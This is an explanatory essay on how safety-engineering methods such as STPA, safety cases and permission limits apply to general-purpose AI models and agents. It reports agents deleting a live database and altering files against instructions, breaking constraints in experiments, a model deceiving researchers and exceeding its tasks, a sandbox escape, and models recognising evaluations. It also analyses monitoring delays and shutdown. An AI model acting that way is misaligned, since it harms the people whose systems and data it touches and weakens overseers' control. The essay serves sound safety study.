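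The voting and comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 10 April 2026 according to IEC, or 11 April according to ISO/IEC. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft and knew of no finished standard on AI in safety-critical systems in general. The committees must resolve the comments and approve a final text before publishing it. Machine builders will probably not have it when the EU Machinery Regulation begins to apply in January 2027.

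## General-purpose AI models: which safety-engineering methods carry over

Researchers began adapting safety engineering to machine learning several years before general-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, became common. Developers build these models for many tasks. The same model can answer medical questions, write software or, when connected to other programs, act as an agent that sends e-mails and changes databases. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is hard to apply to such a model because engineers must know the safety function before they can choose a usage level.

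### From four strategies to safety cases

An early attempt came from IBM. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, started from the way training works. A training program lowers the average loss over m examples:

average loss = (1/m) × Σ loss on each example

A low average can hide serious errors. If a diagnostic model is right about 990 patients and wrong about all ten who have a rare disease, its error rate is only 1%. The training examples may also differ from the cases the model meets later, in ways nobody can put a probability on. Varshney therefore defined safety as reducing this uncertainty as well as the calculable risk, and looked for machine-learning versions of four established engineering strategies:

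| Strategy | Conventional example | Version for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can interpret, without features that have no causal link to the answer |
| Safety reserves | A structure that can carry more than its intended load | The model whose error exceeds the best achievable error by the least in the worst case |
| Safe fail | An electrical fuse | A model that declines to answer, so that a person decides |
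| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training and warnings | Software that guides inexperienced users; open code and data for auditors |

The second strategy can change which model developers choose. Suppose the best achievable error is 1% in each of two hospitals. Model A has errors of 1% and 6%, and model B has 4% in both. A has the lower average error, 3.5% compared with 4%, but it exceeds the best achievable error by 5 points in the second hospital, while B exceeds it by 3 points in both. Developers who don't know where the model will be used would choose B.

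"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published later in 2016, dealt with systems that act. Its main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to clean faster, or cover its camera so that it sees no dirt. The paper described five research problems: avoiding side effects, preventing a system from exploiting its reward, supervising it when people can give feedback only occasionally, letting it explore safely, and coping with unfamiliar conditions. It did not offer a process for showing that a particular product was safe.

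Automated driving researchers took up Varshney's strategies. Mohseni and colleagues considered inherently safe AI too far off and focused on safe failure and safety margins. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) concluded that conventional safety standards did not apply directly to learning algorithms, and recommended limiting the conditions in which critical learned functions operate.

In 2024, researchers began proposing safety cases for the most capable models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces this work to papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind referred to them in their safety frameworks. Some of these cases rest on inability, meaning that the model could not carry out a cyberattack, for instance, even if it tried.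 This argument holds only until a more capable model arrives. Other cases rest on control, meaning that safeguards would stop such an attack.

### No fixed function, equipment or safe state

The conventional safety process starts with a particular machine, which IEC 61508 calls the equipment under control. Engineers know what the machine is for and can list the ways it could injure people. The developer of a general-purpose model often knows neither its purpose nor the harm it could cause, because customers decide after release whether it will draft letters or manage a hospital's appointments. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a presentation from Amazon Robotics, notes that classical standards assume behaviour is fully specified at design time. A pedestrian detector's behaviour was not fully specified either, but its developers knew what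 task it had to perform.

Stopping a general-purpose model is also a less complete safeguard than stopping a robot arm. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. This resembles an emergency stop with a specified response time. But stopping an agent does not recall e-mails it has already sent, and programs it has started may keep running. Stopping it after it has deleted old records but before it has written their replacements itself causes damage. A model that gives medical advice may also cause harm by not responding.

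### A hazard analysis of a coding agent

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that can find hazards even when no part has failed. Analysts treat safety as a problem of control. They map which people and components give commands, who or what receives them, and what information comes back, then look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) used STPA to look for causes of losing control of AI systems.

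Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to an AI agent that writes and changes code inside the company that develops it. The company is a composite, which they assembled from documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had published. The analysis has these steps:

1. **Losses.** The analysts list six outcomes the company cannot accept. One is losing control of its own infrastructure or code.
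2. **Hazards.** STPA uses this word for a dangerous state of the whole system, not for a source of harm. Two of the eight hazards are an agent with more permissions than its task requires, and an agent that works faster than its supervisors can detect problems and intervene.
3. **Constraints.** Each hazard, turned round, gives a requirement. The agent may have only the permissions its current task needs, and detection and intervention must be faster than any action that matters for safety.
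4. **Control structure.** A safety team oversees the software engineers and the agent. The engineers instruct the agent, and both change the company's code.
5. **Unsafe control actions.** For every command, the analysts check four ways in which it could be dangerous.
6. **Loss scenarios.** They work out how each unsafe command could come about.

Step 5 gives the following results for two of the seven commands:

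| How the command could be unsafe | The agent runs a command on a computer | The safety team shuts the agent down |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The agent does not run a command the task needs | The team leaves an agent running that is producing dangerous output |
| Given when it should not be | The agent runs a command that goes beyond its task | The team shuts down an agent that is working normally |
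| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | – | The team acts after the harmful output has appeared |
| Ended too soon or continued too long | – | – |

The first empty cell in the third row is probably an omission, because an agent that deletes records before backing them up has run its commands in the wrong order. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts would produce a different list.

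AI agents have already caused damage by running commands that went beyond their task. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes an agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. In another case, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live system without altering what was already there. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start.

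In one loss scenario for such a command, the agent understands its task more broadly than the person who set it. A clearer instruction might help, but the constraint in step 3 leads to a stronger measure, withdrawing the agent's permission to change the database during the freeze. The analysis then has to cover that measure too. In another scenario, an engineer withdraws the permission, but the agent keeps its access through a login credential issued earlier. The company would also have to cancel old credentials and test that this works.

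Late shutdown is mainly a matter of timing. The published material that Carlucci and colleagues used includes a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. Suppose a company has that delay and OpenAI's 35-second stop, and its agent runs a command every ten seconds:

- commands before the monitor raises an alarm: 1,800 / 10 = 180
- further commands before the agent stops: 35 / 10 = 3 or 4

Cutting the stopping time to five seconds would prevent three commands, while cutting the monitoring delay to one minute would prevent 174. These figures leave out the time a person needs to read the alarm and decide, which is a separate scenario. If faster monitoring is impossible, the company can slow the agent down or hold back its output until the monitor catches up. As with the laser scanner, safety depends on the total time from detection to standstill.

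Carlucci and colleagues also looked for ways safeguards weaken even when everyone does their job. When the company switches to a new model, the agent's behaviour changes abruptly, but the monitors are still tuned to the old model. Human reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, so they tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Neither problem would appear in a test of the model alone.

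In the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues, a language model proposed about 250 loss scenarios and another instance of it grouped them into 35 types, so the list may leave out scenarios that such models tend to miss. The researchers had no operating data and did not confirm that any of the hazards occurs at a real company. They also gave no probabilities, so a manager can't use the result to decide which problem to fix first.

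### Limiting what an agent can do

Experiments support the emphasis on permissions. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested agents on tasks such as cleaning up old data, where permanently deleting records was forbidden. The experiments varied whether the agent's information about its constraints was intact and whether it could actually carry out the forbidden action. They counted how often the agent broke the constraint:

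| Information about constraints | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0% | 9.3% |
| Degraded | 0% | About 55% |

The 55% is inferred from the reported average of 32.2% for the right-hand column, assuming both rows contain equally many runs. The zeros are true almost by definition, since an agent can't do what its permissions rule out. Even with its instructions intact, the agent broke them in 9.3% of runs, or about one in eleven. If that were a failure rate on demand, it would only just fall within the SIL 1 band. The tasks were designed to tempt the agent, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower, but instructions alone are clearly a weak safeguard.

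Engineers can sometimes turn such limits into guarantees. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) analysed an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and notifies the people affected. In their example, the agent moves a meeting and tells colleagues that the user has an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease. Using an analysis based on STPA, they started from the user's interest in privacy, identified a corresponding loss, and derived a requirement that notifications contain no private information.

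A language model might ignore that requirement, so Doshi and colleagues restate it as a rule that no data labelled private may reach the e-mail tool unless the user agrees. A separate program would check every tool call before it takes effect, like the safety cage in the factory section. They described the arrangement in a formal language and had another program search all sequences of steps up to a set length. It quickly found leaks without the rule but none with it, and the agent could still do its job with the rule in place. The guarantee depends on correct labels and so far covers only a mathematical model.

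Developers already use simpler versions of these measures. In interviews for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 15 of 35 participants said they restricted how freely their agents could adapt, for instance by fixing the sequence of steps, and nine said they controlled which data and tools an agent could use. Some made every action reversible, which partly makes up for the lack of a safe state because the company can undo the agent's actions instead of only stopping it.

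Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent because they consider it difficult to state precise safety requirements for one with a wide scope. Narrowing the task restores something like an operational design domain, but it gives up some of the generality that customers buy these models for.

### Release decisions and incident reports

Engineers set the tolerable failure rate for a safety function before they design it, and they rework a design that misses it. OpenAI made a comparable decision in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. According to *OpenAI delays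 latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the company's head of safety systems explained that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The persistence that makes an agent useful on long tasks also makes it more likely to work around a restriction, so the model could fall short on safety even though nothing had broken.

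The decision shows that a failed safety test can stop a commercial product. But unlike in functional safety, the company sets its own limit. OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework, its main set of rules for severe risks, and can change it, whereas a car maker can't rewrite ISO 26262 when a product approaches a limit. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after a model called Astra had come close to its critical threshold for cyber capabilities. A revision can also make rules stricter, and OpenAI made real sacrifices at the time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), its new monitoring added about 20% to computing needs, and it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning.

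OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit the EU code and Californian law. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it depends on legal thresholds for computing power, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. An outsider checking whether a model passed therefore needs to know which definition was used.

Companies have become more open about incidents. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox, a closed test environment. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" (October 2026). Such reports help engineers find hazards, as HSE's 34 incidents did, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of tasks the agents performed.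 Nineteen cases would be alarming in 100,000 tasks but a very good record in a billion if the company had noticed every failure.

Speed of reporting also matters. According to Carlucci and colleagues, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026). The Californian deadlines don't necessarily apply to such an incident, so they are of limited use to victims elsewhere.

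### Assessors and named responsibilities

For AI, the evaluation organisation METR has taken on part of the functional safety assessor's role. In its November 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR found that the report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. An independent assessor is meant to catch such errors, since a company's own staff may overlook or play down an inconvenient trend.

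However, the review came about three months after the report, and METR had no agreed standard for passing or failing Anthropic and no power to stop a release. The arrangement does give METR more access than a conventional assessment would. Functional safety assessors can check only a sample of the work and rely heavily on records, whereas Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

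The rules on responsibility come closest to established practice. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Commitment 8 concerns who manages systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from October, explains that developers must define and assign four responsibilities:

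- oversight of how the company manages risk
- ownership of the risks, which means managing them
- support and monitoring
- assurance that the arrangements are adequate

Developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they allocate responsibility, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. They must also promote a healthy risk culture. The report compares these rules with good practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a checklist for assigning the four roles.

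Uber's test programme in Tempe had no dedicated safety manager, so rules that assign responsibility for safety address a known cause of accidents. They also fill a gap that Carlucci and colleagues found in published documents about AI companies, which described powers such as pausing a model or reporting an incident without saying who held them. The documents named someone who could allow wider use of a model before an audit was complete, but nobody with the corresponding power to restrict it. Companies may have made these appointments without publishing them. Even when responsibility is clearly assigned, the person who owns the risk may accept too much of it, because the assignment doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable.

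### When the model suspects a test

A shutdown valve moves the same way in a test as in a real emergency, but a language model may behave differently when it is tested. Its input can contain signs of a test, such as an invented company or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. If the model acts more carefully when it recognises these signs, the test will overstate how carefully it behaves in real use.

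In "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

The formula for failure-free demands shows how much evidence this could cost. Suppose testers see no misbehaviour in 3,000 runs:

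- upper bound if all runs count: 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%
- runs without suspicion: 4% of 3,000 = 120
- upper bound if only those runs count: 3 / 120 = 2.5%

The testers would need 75,000 runs to get back to 0.1%. This figure is pessimistic because it excludes every run in which the model considered that it might be in a test. A model that considers this may behave no differently, in which case all 3,000 runs count, but the testers can't simply assume so. The 120 remaining runs may also be unusual in other ways. Limits on permissions don't have this weakness, because a blocked command stays blocked whatever the model concludes about its situation.

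### Borrowed words or unsuitable methods?

Some safety engineers think AI companies have adopted their vocabulary without their discipline. Heidy Khlaaf argued in "Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems" (2023) that AI developers used terms such as safety and risk loosely and should define an operational design domain before assessing a model. In "System Safety and Artificial Intelligence" (2022), Roel Dobbe drew on Leveson's work to argue that safety depends on the whole system, including the people and organisations around the software. He later co-wrote *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a guide to using STPA on AI systems. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2026) similarly criticise red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, for concentrating on the model instead of the system and lacking a connection to real-world harm.

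Feakins and colleagues examined safety cases for AI and found that many rely only on tests at the end of development that revealed no dangerous behaviour. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not because test aircraft did not crash. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on test evidence, without an argument connecting the two. SMIRK's developers at least had to state why their test data were relevant, so outsiders could challenge their reasoning.

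The critics also question the definition of harm. Clymer and colleagues consider catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only at that scale. An engineer would record the hazard much earlier. The deleted database is a useful warning even though nobody died.

The opposing view is that many older methods don't suit these models. Carlucci and colleagues considered several established methods before choosing STPA. Fault trees need a definite event to trace back, but a company may lose control of its code gradually. Hazard and operability studies need a process whose parts have a clear purpose. Analyzing component failures misses dangers that arise when every component works. Calculating a probability is even harder, because there has never been a catastrophic loss of control from which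 to estimate a frequency. Feakins and colleagues agree in part, and expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on such unpredictable systems. If even a tiny chance of human extinction counts as infinitely severe, multiplying probability by severity gives every model an infinite risk, so the result can't be used to choose between them.

The labels can also be misleading. Feakins and colleagues see a possible counterpart to SILs in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, though industry standards define SILs and the companies define their own levels. A SIL sets how dependable a protective function must be, whereas the companies' levels start from how dangerous a model's abilities are. A company can therefore announce a higher level without saying how often its safeguards may fail.

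The two sides disagree less than it seems. Critics can fairly ask for hazard analysis from the start, named responsibilities and independent checks, none of which requires a predictable model. Khlaaf and Dobbe do not ask for a language model's failure rate, and IEC 61508 itself relies on controlled development for software because nobody could measure how often software fails. The objection based on adaptive systems is stronger against the analyses themselves. The method Carlucci and colleagues used to study how safeguards weaken assumes that people and machines do their best under imperfect conditions, and they acknowledge that a model deliberately working against its controls would violate this assumption. Engineers would then have to treat the model partly as a security threat and look for the most damaging action it could take, however unlikely that action seemed in testing.
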